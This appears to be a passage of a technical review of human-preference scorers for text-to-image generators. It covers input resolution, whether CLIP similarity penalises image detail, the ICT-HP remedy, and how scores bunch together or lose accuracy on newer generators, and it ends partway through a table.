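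A test with cropped images supports the same conclusion. Asperti trained a classifier on the embeddings of random crops. Its accuracy was 51.6%, barely above chance, when the crops were 10% as wide as the image's shorter side, and 94.3% when they were 40% as wide. The encoder receives every crop at the same input size, so a small crop magnifies the texture, but texture alone was almost useless to the classifier.

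These results concern who made a painting, so they bear only indirectly on whether people like it. Fine detail also had some influence, since the cosine similarity between the original embedding and the one from the 112-pixel copy was about 0.86 rather than 1. In another experiment, Asperti altered pixels by less than 5% of the brightness range. People could hardly see the changes, but the embeddings moved a long way across the plot. CLIP evidently responds to some subtle changes, though not necessarily to those that people notice.

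### Whether people's preferences depend on detail

*JoLT* (Koroglu, Jeanneret and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful test because it measures detail and appeal separately. The paper compares its method, which adds detail to 4096-pixel images, with three others that use the same generator, a version of FLUX.2. Amazon Mechanical Turk workers saw one image from JoLT and one from a rival method, and chose which was more detailed and which was more artistically appealing.

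| Rival method | JoLT's image more detailed | JoLT's image more appealing |
|---|---|---|
| SEGA | 77.3% | 68.0% |
| ResDiT | 76.0% | 71.0% |
| DemoFusion | 76.3% | 46.3% |

JoLT's advantage in detail was almost the same against all three rivals, but its advantage in appeal ranged from large to none. The 46.3% has a margin of error of 5.7 points, so it is compatible with an even split. People clearly noticed the extra detail, but their preferences must have depended on something else. Koroglu and colleagues suspect that very dense detail can make a whole scene harder to read.

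JoLT mostly adds objects and figures, which limits how far the study applies here. People might not care whether a scene is busier but still strongly prefer realistic skin to waxy skin.

Koroglu and colleagues also note that HPS v2.1, ImageReward and PickScore did not consistently match the user study's results. This mismatch is consistent with the resolution argument but doesn't show that resolution caused it. Even a scorer that measured detail perfectly would have mispredicted appeal in the comparison with DemoFusion.

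Research on photographs gives more support to the view that detail matters. *Charm* (Behrad, Tuytelaars and Wagemans, 2025) keeps some patches of a photograph at full resolution and shrinks the rest. This raised the correlation between predicted and human ratings on all five aesthetics datasets tested. On AVA, the photography-contest collection used for LAION-Aesthetics, the correlation rose from 0.734 to 0.779. On PARA, another photograph collection, it rose from 0.904 to 0.938 with images limited to 1,024 pixels along the edge, and only to 0.940 with a limit of 1,500.

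The gains levelled off quickly, and resolution may not explain all of them. Behrad and colleagues also preserved each photograph's aspect ratio and gave the model patches at two scales, either of which could have helped.

*Theme-Aware Aesthetic Distribution Prediction With Full-Resolution Photographs* (2019) isolates the effect of size better by comparing original photographs with copies shrunk to no more than 400 pixels along the edge. The originals gave better predictions even when the network's internal grid of features stayed the same size. So, at least for photographs, shrinking removes information that helps predict ratings. However, the network was an older, convolutional type, and it predicted ratings of single photographs rather than choices between generated images.

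### What happens when the input gets larger

*Pinterest Canvas* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes Pinterest's system for generating new backgrounds for product photographs and extending existing ones. A scorer trained on past human reviews picks the candidate least likely to contain defects. To capture fine detail, the team enlarged the scorer's input from a padded 224 by 224 square to 416 by 608, the size of the generated images. By the same arithmetic as before, the scorer now receives about seven times as many pixels of the picture, excluding padding.

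This shows that a team with a practical need for accuracy thought the old input too small, but Wang and colleagues give no separate result to show how much the change helped. They also began to supply the original photograph alongside the generated one, and report that this improved defect detection. However, finding a smudged edge on a product depends more on detail than judging general preference does.

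Ping, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *PaCo-RL*, measured how well scores agree across image sizes. They used FLUX.1 to make sets of images at 1,024, 512 and 256 pixels and scored each set for aesthetics, prompt match and consistency. Scores at 1,024 and 512 pixels correlated at 0.725 to 0.848. Agreement was much weaker at 256 pixels, especially for aesthetics and consistency.

They found a similar threshold when they used the scores to train the generator. Training at 512 pixels started with lower scores but caught up with 1,024-pixel training after about 50 passes, while training at 256 pixels failed. They attribute the failure to a lack of visible detail.

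The generator could also explain this result, because Ping and colleagues generated small images rather than shrinking large ones. A generator asked for a 256-pixel image may draw a different and worse picture, which should change the scores even if the scorer loses no information. Each image was also a grid of four pictures, so each picture was 512, 256 or 128 pixels wide. Agreement broke down somewhere between 256 and 128 pixels per picture, and 224 is near the top of that range. The result is a reason to be wary of very small inputs, but it doesn't establish that 224 pixels is too few.

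*DRM* (2026) comes closest to a controlled test of image resolution on preference pairs. It presents a scorer built from the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and compares two versions trained on the same pairs, one with 256-pixel images and the other with 512-pixel images.

| Test set | Accuracy at 256 pixels | Accuracy at 512 pixels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 62.9% | 64.1% | 1.2 points |
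| Pick-a-Pic | 72.1% | 73.4% | 1.3 points |
| HPSv2 | 80.1% | 82.2% | 2.1 points |
| HPSv3 | 71.9% | 74.0% | 2.1 points |

Quadrupling the number of input pixels improved accuracy slightly on every test set. The gain was the same on the HPSv2 pairs, which come from older generators, as on the HPSv3 pairs, which include much newer ones. If lost detail were the main reason scorers struggle with newer generators, the larger input should have helped more on the newer images.

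The HPSv3 row also gives a rough estimate of how much resolution matters. On those pairs, HPSv2 is 65.3% accurate, the 256-pixel version of the new scorer is 71.9% accurate, and the 512-pixel version is 74.0% accurate. Because a 256-pixel input is only slightly larger than HPSv2's, about three quarters of the 512-pixel version's improvement over HPSv2 came without a substantial increase in resolution. Newer training pairs and a different base model probably account for most of that share.

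This estimate is uncertain because it rests on one training run at each size. The base model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, is an image generator and not a CLIP encoder, so a larger input might help CLIP more or less than it helped this model. It also normally makes images larger than 256 pixels, which may put the 256-pixel version at a disadvantage unrelated to visible detail.

Feeding larger images to an existing encoder does not seem to be enough. *CLIMP* (Shabtay, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) trained several CLIP-style models at 224 pixels, then ran them at 320 and 384. At 384 pixels, accuracy at naming the contents of an image fell by 0.4 to 2.4 points. Results for matching images with captions changed little, as some models gained up to about 3 points and others lost slightly. An encoder probably has to train on larger images to use them well, and even then image-text similarity would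 still penalise extra detail.

*iDETEX* (2025), a vision-language model that describes and locates flaws in images, generally performed better with higher-resolution inputs. But it looks for technical faults such as blur, which often involve fine detail.

### SigLIP-based predictors

Aesthetic Predictor V2.5, a successor to the LAION predictor, takes a larger input than the standard scorers. It puts a small network on top of SigLIP, an encoder similar to CLIP but trained to classify each image-caption pair separately as matching or not. Its version of SigLIP takes 384-pixel images. Shrinking a 1024-pixel image to that size keeps 14% of the pixels, about three times as many as shrinking it to 224, and preserves patterns that repeat as often as every 5.3 pixels.

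Han and colleagues scored their four generators with this predictor. At standard settings, Stable Diffusion 3 averaged 5.66, Stable Diffusion 3.5 averaged 6.21 and FLUX.1 averaged 6.06, although they ran FLUX.1 at only 512 pixels to save computing time. Qwen-Image averaged 2.57, yet it had the highest score of the four for matching its prompts.

The low score for the Qwen-Image pictures could come from a fault in how the researchers produced or processed them, or from a failure of the predictor. The researchers don't explain the score, and they collected no human ratings that could settle the question. A larger input evidently does not guarantee plausible scores. The comparison with LAION-Aesthetics is weak evidence about the effect of resolution, because the newer predictor also has a different encoder. HPSv3 has the same problem, since its makers trained it on 448-pixel images but also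 changed the base model and the training data.

### A test that would isolate resolution

No published experiment appears to vary only the input size of a CLIP-based preference scorer. Researchers could easily run one by fine-tuning two copies of the same encoder on the same preference pairs, both with a 448-pixel input. One copy would receive images shrunk to 448 pixels, and the other would receive images shrunk to 224 pixels and then enlarged to 448. Both would have the same number of patches, starting weights and training, so any difference in accuracy would come from the detail lost at 224 pixels.

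The test pairs should include images from both old and new generators. If the resolution argument is right, the first scorer will have a larger advantage on the new ones. With 10,000 pairs from each group and an accuracy near 70%, the standard error of each accuracy figure would be about half a percentage point, small enough to detect differences like those in *DRM*. The 500 examples in the Pick-a-Pic test would be too few.

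A second experiment could have one group of raters compare the original images and another compare 224-pixel copies, enlarged to the same size on screen. If the two groups agreed as often as raters within one group agree with each other, the lost detail would hardly affect preferences, and resolution could not explain the scorers' errors. If they agreed much less often, especially on pairs from newer generators, that would support the resolution explanation, which now lacks such evidence.

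## Why image-text similarity can penalise detail

Contrastive training could make CLIP-based scorers misjudge detailed images at any resolution. CLIP was trained to match images with captions, which mention only a small part of what a picture shows. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that an encoder trained this way keeps what the caption describes and treats the rest of the image as surplus. A simple picture that shows only what the prompt asks for would then outscore a richer one that people like more, and scorers fine-tuned from CLIP or BLIP would have the same fault. Their experiments show a clear penalty for detail in plain CLIP similarity but a much smaller one in PickScore and HPSv2.

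### The formula and a worked example

The argument starts by splitting the information in an image into two parts:

I(v) = I(v;t) + I(v|t)

Here v is the image and t is the prompt. I(v;t) is the information they share, and I(v|t) is everything else in the image, such as texture, lighting and background objects. Ba and colleagues then approximate the CLIP score as

CLIP(v, t) ≈ I(v;t) / √(I(t) · I(v))

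where I(t) is the information in the prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prompt contains 9 units of information and three generators of increasing quality each draw it.

| Generator | Shared with prompt | Unshared | Total | Approximate CLIP score | Share of prompt covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4 | 12 | 16 | 4 / (3 × 4) = 0.33 | 44% |
| Better | 8 | 17 | 25 | 8 / (3 × 5) = 0.53 | 89% |
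| Recent | 9 | 72 | 81 | 9 / (3 × 9) = 0.33 | 100% |

The score rises at first, as the generators depict more of the prompt. It then falls, because the information shared by the image and prompt grows by only one unit while image detail absent from the prompt more than quadruples. The recent generator scores no higher than the early one, even though it depicts the entire prompt.

In general, the score falls when total information grows by a larger factor than the square of the factor by which shared information grows. It falls between the last two rows because total information grows by a factor of 3.24, while shared information grows by a factor of 1.125, whose square is 1.27. Once an image covers the whole prompt, shared information can't grow, so any further detail lowers the score. This would explain why the older scorers worked well on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which often missed parts of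 the prompt, and less well on its successors.

The split is a standard identity in information theory, but the approximation is a heuristic that Ba and colleagues do not derive. The approximation has the same form as the cosine formula, with shared information in place of the dot product and total information in place of the squared lengths. But CLIP's training does not make the length of an embedding measure the information in a picture. Mutual information is also an average over many image-caption pairs, whereas CLIP scores one pair at a time.

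### What the training objective rewards

An exact result exists for the similarity that CLIP's training aims at. As Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*, explain, the contrastive loss is lowest when the similarity equals the pointwise mutual information, up to a constant:

similarity(v, t) = ln [ p(v, t) / (p(v) p(t)) ] + constant

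Here p(v, t) is the probability of finding the image and caption together, and p(v) and p(t) are their separate probabilities. For a fixed prompt, the formula ranks images by p(t|v), the probability that image v would come with caption t. It doesn't divide by the information in the image.

This ideal score can still penalise detail, for a different reason. Suppose 1 in 100 people would caption a plain photograph of a dog "a dog". If the dog is lifting weights in a gym, perhaps only 1 in 400 would write that, since most would mention the gym. The second picture scores lower by ln 4, or about 1.39. With HPSv2's multiplier of 100, that is a cosine difference of 0.014.

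Sharper fur on the same dog would hardly change how people caption the image, so it would hardly change the ideal score. The training objective is therefore a reason to expect lower scores when an image adds content that people would mention in a caption, but not when it only renders the same content better.

Real encoders only approximate the ideal. Uesaka and colleagues point out that a caption such as "a photo of dogs" fits many different pictures, which is hard to express with one embedding per picture and one per caption.

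### How much surplus the embedding contains

A cosine can fall because of surplus detail only if that detail reaches the embedding. Suppose the image embedding has a component of length a in the direction of the caption embedding and a component of length b at right angles to it. Then

cos = a / √(a² + b²)

With a = 3 and b = 4, the cosine is 0.60. If extra content raises b to 6, the cosine drops to 0.45. This penalty shrinks as the encoder discards more of what the caption leaves out. If the encoder discarded all of it, b would stay unchanged and the extra content would not lower the cosine. This is awkward for Ba and colleagues, who also write that CLIP's encoders extract only minimal information from the image.

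Theorists disagree about how much CLIP discards. *CIBR* (2025) argues that CLIP implicitly compresses images and captions towards what they have in common. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, describes the support for this claim as a proposition with a proof sketch. It also reports that *CIBR* improved on CLIP by explicitly penalising information that the image and caption do not share, which suggests that ordinary training had not removed all of it.

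Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Multimodal Representations through an Information Bottleneck*, used simple synthetic images to measure how much an image embedding retains about properties its paired description omits. They trained an image encoder contrastively against a list of each image's properties with one left out, then tested whether a linear classifier could recover that property from the image embedding. With a small vision transformer, the classifier removed at least 54% to 64% of the uncertainty about an object's colour, but only 1% to 3% of the uncertainty about its location. The contrastive loss evidently does not force unmentioned properties out of the embedding, although some disappear anyway. Deeper encoders lost more of them, so these percentages may not apply to CLIP.

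Captions affect how much weight a model gives each property of an image. In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) trained models on the same images of handwritten digits, which varied in colour, thickness and other properties. They changed only which property the captions always mentioned, and each model's embeddings became most sensitive to that property.

Their explanation is that the image encoder processes an image without access to the caption it will be matched with. It therefore does best by devoting most of the embedding to things that captions nearly always mention, usually the main objects. Overall word frequency doesn't explain the pattern, since attribute words outnumber object words in the captions of LAION-2B, a large web dataset.

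Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) tested an extreme case in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*. They added matching but meaningless identifiers to images and their captions, then fine-tuned CLIP on them. The model relied mainly on the identifiers and neglected much of the real content, because the identifiers were enough to match each image to its caption.

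Qualities that captions rarely mention therefore probably take up only a small part of CLIP's embedding, so a large penalty for them is unlikely. But this could still hurt a scorer by leaving it little information from which to learn that people like those qualities.

### Images made from enriched prompts

Ba and colleagues tested for a penalty directly, using 800 prompts from DiffusionDB and COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. Large language models enriched the prompts by adding description and style, and six generators made images from both versions. The paper implies that the scorers compared both images with the original prompt. The table gives the change in average score from the plain images to the enriched ones. For PickScore, it also gives the preference predicted from that change by the Bradley-Terry formula.

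| Generator | CLIP similarity | PickScore | Predicted preference for the plain image | LAION-Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | −8.0% | −1.4% | 57% | +4.8% |
| SDXL | −7.9% | −0.3% | 52% | +6.4% |
| SD3.5-Turbo | −4.1% | −0.1% | 51% | +3.4% |
| SD3.5-Large-Turbo | −6.2% | −0.4% | 52% | +4.7% |
| FLUX.1-schnell | −4.0% | −0.4% | 52% | +3.9% |
| FLUX.1-dev | −2.1% | −0.6% | 53% | +3.1% |

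CLIP similarity, PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2 all fell for every generator. But PickScore's falls were tiny. For every generator except Stable Diffusion 1.5, they amount to a prediction that people would be almost evenly split.

Measuring each fall against the differences between generators makes the scorers comparable. On the plain prompts, average CLIP similarity ranged from 0.333 to 0.367 across the six generators, and enrichment lowered it by 0.019 on average, or 55% of that range. For PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2, the fall was only about 10% of the range. Stable Diffusion 1.5 widens the range for those three, but without it the fall is still 51% for CLIP and 26% for PickScore. Training on human preferences had apparently removed much of the penalty. That fits Kirstain and colleagues' finding that PickScore became less accurate when they kept part of CLIP's contrastive task.

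Scores rose for all six generators on LAION-Aesthetics, which uses only a CLIP image embedding. CLIP's image encoder therefore captures the added detail, in a form that a simple weighted sum can turn into a higher score. Scores fell only when the scorer compared the image with the prompt.

Enriching the prompts lowered CLIP similarity most for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and least for FLUX.1-dev. This doesn't fit well with the theory that surplus detail lowers the score, because the best generators can render the most detail and so should lose the most. Newer generators may add detail even to plain prompts, so enriching the prompt changes their images less. Older ones may depict the main subject less faithfully when the prompt gets longer, in which case their lower scores are justified.

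A lower score can be right even when the generator follows the enriched prompt perfectly. In one example from Ba and colleagues, the original prompt is for an oil painting of a dog doing weights. The enriched prompt specifies a muscular dog in a gym, a dramatic angle, Rembrandt lighting and a gradient background. These details don't contradict the request, but the user didn't ask for a gym, so a score for matching the original prompt can reasonably be lower.

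No one asked people to compare these images. The evidence that the enriched ones are better is their higher LAION-Aesthetics score, which comes from one of the older scorers. A direct test would show people both images beside the original prompt. PickScore rates the average pair as nearly tied, which would be wrong if 70% of people chose the enriched image and right if they split evenly.

### The proposed remedy

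Ba and colleagues built a dataset called Pick-High to train scorers that don't penalise detail. They took 360,000 fairly short prompts from Pick-a-Pic, enriched them with a small GPT-2 model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large to generate images from the results. They added each new image to an existing Pick-a-Pic pair to form a triplet, ranking the new image first, the image that a Pick-a-Pic user preferred second, and the rejected image third.

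Their ICT (image-contained-text) score aims to measure I(v;t) / I(t), the share of the prompt that the image covers. This is the last column of the worked example, where extra detail costs nothing. The quantity can't be measured directly, so the training targets use CLIP similarity with a cap:

target = min(CLIP similarity / θ, 1)

If the threshold θ were 0.30, a preferred image with a similarity of 0.27 would get a target of 0.90, and a rejected image at 0.24 would get 0.80. Anything above 0.30 would get 1. The rejected image's target cannot exceed the preferred one's, and the new image gets 1 whatever its similarity. Ba and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP-H to predict these targets, with a target of 0 for images paired with the wrong prompt.

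The cap stops extra similarity from counting, so ICT does not favour one image over another once both cover the prompt. A second model, the HP (High-Preference) score, is used to rank such images. It does not use the prompt and is trained to score the three images of each triplet in the right order, with a margin of 0.2 between neighbours. The combined ICT-HP score is the product of the two, so an image needs to do well on both. The code in *Model Card for ICT (Image-Contained-Text) Model* uses CLIP-H's standard image processor, so the method changes the training but not the small input size.

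### Accuracy on human choices and on constructed pairs

Ba and colleagues tested the scorers on all three pairs within each triplet. Only the first column below records choices that people made.

| Scorer | Preferred over rejected | New over preferred | New over rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.3% | 52.8% | 63.8% |
| LAION-Aesthetics | 50.9% | 77.8% | 75.8% |
| ImageReward | 64.6% | 58.0% | 68.8% |
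| HPSv2 | 67.0% | 71.6% | 80.0% |
| PickScore | 74.8% | 75.4% | 86.9% |
| ICT | 64.7% | 100% | 100% |
| HP | 65.0% | 100% | 100% |
| ICT-HP | 66.4% | 100% | 100% |

ICT-HP averages 88.8% across the three columns, and PickScore averages 79.0%. All of that lead comes from pairs built so that the new image always counts as the better one. Experts reviewed 1,000 items from Pick-High and found that 95% of the images met the requirements, but they checked the images' content, not whether people prefer them.

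Perfect accuracy is suspicious because Wu and colleagues' annotators disagreed about some pairs even when one generator was much weaker than the other. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large made all of the new images and none of the others, so a scorer could reach 100% by recognising that generator's style. Asperti's separation of human and AI paintings suggests that CLIP embeddings contain such clues. The new models also reach 100% with the standard small input, so whatever distinguishes the new images remains after they are shrunk.

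On the human choices, ICT-HP is 8.4 points behind PickScore. PickScore has an advantage there because it trained on Pick-a-Pic, but ICT-HP's training data also included Pick-a-Pic pairs. ICT-HP still did no better than HPSv2, which trained on a different dataset, and was only two points better than CLIP with no fine-tuning. The ICT targets for these images come largely from CLIP similarity, which probably explains why ICT scores so close to CLIP.

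The older scorers' results on the new images are hard to reconcile with the claim that these scorers underrate detailed images. PickScore rated the new image higher than the earlier favourite in 75.4% of pairs, and HPSv2 did so in 71.6%. A scorer with a strong bias against detail should rate the new image higher in fewer than 50% of pairs, but even plain CLIP did so in slightly more than 50%.

The two results can both be right because the experiments compare different things. In the test with 800 prompts, one generator made both images and only the prompt changed. In the triplets, the new image also came from a stronger generator, and that advantage seems to have outweighed any penalty for the added content. The triplets are closer to how researchers use scorers to compare old and new generators, and in them PickScore and HPSv2 usually favoured the newer one.

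Average scores on the 800 plain prompts support the same interpretation. CLIP similarity ranked FLUX.1-dev last of the six generators, just below Stable Diffusion 1.5, while PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2 all ranked Stable Diffusion 1.5 last by a wide margin.

### Training SD3.5-Turbo on each score

Ba and colleagues also used the scorers as reward models for SD3.5-Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5. The generator made each image in eight denoising steps, and training used the scorer's gradients to adjust the last three. They measured how well the results followed prompts with GenEval, a benchmark that checks for the requested objects, counts, colours and positions. Ten annotators compared some of the trained versions with the original on 300 prompts.

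| Reward model | GenEval score | Human win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 0.69 | – |
| CLIP similarity | 0.13 | not reported |
| ImageReward | 0.70 | not reported |
| HPSv2 | 0.69 | not reported |
| PickScore | 0.66 | not reported |
| ICT | 0.71 | 56.2% |
| ICT-HP | 0.70 | 67.3% |
| HP | not reported | 70.9% |

Training on plain CLIP similarity made the generator collapse. Its GenEval score fell from 0.99 to 0.38 for drawing a single object, and from 0.87 to 0.04 for two objects. This collapse is a good reason not to train on CLIP similarity, but the information argument doesn't explain it. A reward that favoured plain, literal pictures should have produced pictures that did well on GenEval. The cause was more likely unstable training, or images that exploited some other weakness in CLIP.

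PickScore also did not fit Ba and colleagues' prediction that older reward models would push a strong generator towards sparse images. They report that training on PickScore added detail but distorted style and colour. The generator's GenEval colour score fell from 0.80 to 0.74, but its average LAION-Aesthetics score rose from 6.56 to 6.92, the highest of all the versions.

The human comparisons suggest that removing the penalty helped less than training with HP. ICT removes the penalty most directly, but the version trained with ICT beat the original in only 56.2% of comparisons. If each of the 300 prompts counts as one comparison, the standard error is about 2.9 points, so that gain is uncertain. HP ignores the prompt and mainly trains the generator to imitate the look of the new images, and the HP version beat the original in 70.9% of comparisons. Annotators also preferred the HP version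 to the PickScore-trained one in 61.7% of comparisons, and the ICT-HP version to the PickScore-trained one in 71.4%.

The older scorers, like the annotators, rated the HP version above the original. Its average PickScore rose from 22.03 to 22.23 and its ImageReward score from 0.96 to 1.07, with slight rises in HPSv2 and CLIP similarity. But PickScore rated the version trained to maximise it even higher, at an average of 22.72, although people preferred the HP version.

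## Saturation: what it means and how it shows in the data

PickScore and HPSv2 penalize detail only slightly, so that penalty can't explain much of their trouble with newer generators. Researchers often call this trouble saturation, a word that covers three different problems. A scorer can give good generators almost the same average score, lose pairwise accuracy on images from newer generators, or rank a better generator below a worse one. The evidence is strongest for lost accuracy. Near-equal averages are also common, though some reflect generators of equal quality, and the few apparent reversals in ranking have other possible explanations.

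Each problem calls for a different observation:

| Problem | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Bunched scores | People clearly prefer one generator, but the scorer's averages predict a nearly even split |
| Lost accuracy | The scorer ranks fewer pairs correctly when the images come from newer generators, although people still agree about those pairs |
| Reversed order | People prefer generator A to generator B, but the scorer gives B a clearly higher average |

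All three observations require human judgements. A list of scores can't establish any of them.

### Bunched averages

Ba and colleagues scored six generators on 800 plain prompts, and the generators' average scores are close together on both PickScore and HPSv2. The table gives HPSv2 in its usual units. The last column uses the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the PickScore gaps into preference probabilities.

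| Generator | Mean PickScore | Mean HPSv2 | Predicted preference for FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 20.689 | 26.7 | 79% |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 21.739 | 27.7 | 57% |
| SDXL | 21.853 | 27.2 | 54% |
| SD3.5-Large-Turbo | 21.950 | 27.7 | 52% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 22.021 | 27.9 | – |
| SD3.5-Turbo | 22.034 | 27.7 | 50% |

The conversion depends on PickScore's scale. Averages near 22 are consistent with cosine similarities near 0.22 and a learned multiplier of about 100, the usual value in CLIP models. Ma and colleagues explain in their comparison of loss functions that PickScore's training turns the difference between two scores directly into a probability, so the Bradley-Terry formula applies without rescaling. FLUX.1-dev's average is 1.332 above Stable Diffusion 1.5's, so its predicted chance of being preferred is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.332)), or 79%. Its average is 0.013 below SD3.5-Turbo's,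 which gives almost exactly 50%. These percentages are rough because the gap varies from prompt to prompt, and averaging the predictions for each prompt would give results somewhat closer to 50%.

The five newer generators score within 0.3 points of each other on PickScore, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 scores more than a point below the lowest of them. Three of the five have the same average HPSv2 score.

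Equal averages might simply mean equal quality. Ba and colleagues collected no human votes on these images, but public ratings allow a rough check. *Evaluating Text-to-Image Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance*, a paper from the 2026 WACV computer vision conference, lists Elo ratings from a public leaderboard for nine generators. FLUX.1-dev has 1083, SD3.5 Large Turbo 1073, SDXL 890 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 664. On the usual Elo scale, the probability that people prefer the higher-rated generator is

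P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap / 400))

By this formula, people would choose FLUX.1-dev over SD3.5 Large Turbo 51% of the time, over SDXL 75% of the time and over Stable Diffusion 1.5 92% of the time. PickScore's near tie between FLUX.1-dev and SD3.5 Large Turbo is therefore probably correct. Its 54% for FLUX.1-dev over SDXL is much too low, so its scores for these two models are bunched more closely than people's preferences justify. The comparison is approximate because the leaderboard's voters judged different images from different prompts, but that alone is unlikely to explain a 21-point difference.

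Ma and colleagues found similar problems with scorers on their own benchmark. HPSv2 gave identical scores to Playground v2.5, Infinity and FLUX.1-dev. PickScore separated the weak generators well but had difficulty with mid-range ones.

### Whether a narrow range of scores matters

Yu and Lu (2026) report in *CAST* that PickScores are close together for newer generators. They scored 307,772 images from Qwen-Image-2512, FLUX.2-dev, HiDream and Z-Image, and the four averages ranged from 0.887 to 0.907 on the paper's scale. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was under 0.05 for every generator, compared with 0.18 to 0.23 for GenEval 2, a newer version of the GenEval benchmark. Yu and Lu conclude that preference scores on strong generators are too similar to be useful for training.

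The coefficient of variation is a poor measure of saturation, because adding a constant to every PickScore would change it without changing any predicted preference. Yu and Lu don't explain how they rescaled PickScore. If they only divided it by a constant, and the original scores averaged about 22, then a coefficient of 0.046 means a standard deviation of about one point. A one-point gap between two images predicts a 73% preference for the higher-scoring one, which is far from a tie. But some of the spread comes from differences between prompts, so the gaps between images for the same prompt must be smaller.

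A narrow range of scores also doesn't prevent training by itself. The reinforcement-learning method that Yu and Lu build on generates a group of images for each prompt, subtracts the group's average from each image's score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This scales small differences up to the size of large ones. A narrow range therefore hurts training only if the small differences are mostly noise.

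Yu and Lu offer some evidence that they are. When they compared two images made by one generator from one prompt, PickScore and GenEval 2 scored the same image higher only 52.5% to 56.7% of the time. But GenEval 2 measures whether the picture contains what the prompt lists, and people may prefer a beautiful picture with four clocks to a dull one with the requested five. Yu and Lu also trained FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Image-2512 on an older scorer and found no consistent improvement, but that scorer was LAION-Aesthetics, not PickScore.

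Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested PickScore more directly in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. They trained FLUX.2-dev on several combinations of rewards. One reward was a checklist, in which a vision-language model answered yes-or-no questions about whether the image showed what the prompt asked for. Two AI judges then compared each trained version with the original generator.

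| Reward | Win rate, judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash | Win rate, judged by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist alone | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| PickScore alone | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| Checklist and PickScore | 57.7% | 53.7% |
| Checklist and a new scorer trained on recent votes | 58.9% | 55.7% |

Adding PickScore to the checklist raised the win rate by 21 points with one judge and 17 with the other. If the differences in PickScore's ratings of FLUX.2-dev images had been noise, adding it should not have helped this much. PickScore also did almost as well as the new scorer, which was trained on about five million votes on recent generators. Small differences in the table mean little, because the judges were AI models and the researchers ran each experiment once and reported the best of five checkpoints.

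Images from older generators also receive scores in a narrow range. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,400 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and methods for improving their composition. CLIP similarity and the first HPS both clustered in a narrow band. Yet HPS had the highest correlation with human ratings of the 12 metrics tested for relations such as a man holding a guitar. Its correlation was 0.535, slightly above the 0.512 for ImageReward, whose scores were more widely spread.

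### Lower accuracy on HPDv3

HPDv3 is the preference dataset that Ma and colleagues collected for HPSv3, adding newer generators and good photographs to HPDv2, the dataset behind HPSv2. All the older scorers are much less accurate on its test pairs:

| Scorer | HPDv2 test | HPDv3 test | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-H, no preference training | 65.1% | 48.6% | 16.5 |
| LAION-Aesthetics | 76.8% | 59.9% | 16.9 |
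| ImageReward | 74.0% | 58.6% | 15.4 |
| PickScore | 79.8% | 65.6% | 14.2 |
| HPS | 77.6% | 63.8% | 13.8 |
| HPSv2 | 83.3% | 65.3% | 18.0 |
| MPS | 83.5% | 64.3% | 19.2 |

These falls are larger than they look because random guessing gets 50%. HPSv2 fell from 33 points above chance on HPDv2 to 15 points above chance on HPDv3, losing more than half of its advantage, and ImageReward lost almost two thirds of its own.

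Newer generators explain only part of this drop. HPSv2 was trained on other HPDv2 pairs labeled by the same annotators, which helped it on the HPDv2 test. PickScore didn't have that advantage, and its drop is four points smaller. HPDv2 is also an unusually easy test. HPSv2 scores 65.3% on HPDv3, about the same as on the ImageReward test (65.7%) and higher than on Pick-a-Pic (63.8%), even though both of those tests use images from early generators.

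People agree more about the HPDv3 pairs than about the ImageReward pairs, so a good scorer should be more accurate on HPDv3. ImageReward's annotators agreed with each other only 65.3% of the time, so a scorer with 65.7% accuracy on that test may be close to the highest accuracy possible. HPSv3 reaches 76.9% on HPDv3, so HPSv2 is at least 11 points below what is possible there.

The HPDv3 test also includes photographs and images from older generators such as GLIDE, VQ-Diffusion and Stable Diffusion 1.1, according to Ma and colleagues' supplement. Many of its prompts are captions that a vision-language model wrote for photographs, and these probably read differently from what users type. The 65.3% is an average over all these pairs. To isolate the effect of newer generators, one would have to calculate accuracy separately for each pair of generators, then compare, for example, the accuracy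 for FLUX.1-dev versus Kolors with that for GLIDE versus Stable Diffusion 1.1. The pairs would also have to be matched on human agreement, since images that people rate about equally are harder to rank whatever the generators' age.

CLIP-H scores 48.6%, slightly worse than guessing, so plain CLIP similarity is useless on this test. But the score is too close to 50% to show that CLIP systematically prefers the worse image.

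### Apparent reversals

The WACV paper gives the average scores of its nine generators on randomly selected COCO captions, next to the leaderboard's Elo ratings. HPSv2's ranking differs from the human ranking in two notable places.

| Generator | Human Elo rating | Mean HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 1083 | 30.74 |
| SD3.5 Large Turbo | 1073 | 26.52 |
| SD3.5 Large | 1069 | 30.07 |
| Playground v2.5 | 997 | 31.56 |
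| SD3 Medium | 944 | 29.80 |
| SDXL | 890 | 28.34 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 752 | 26.58 |
| Janus Pro | 740 | 26.22 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 664 | 26.15 |

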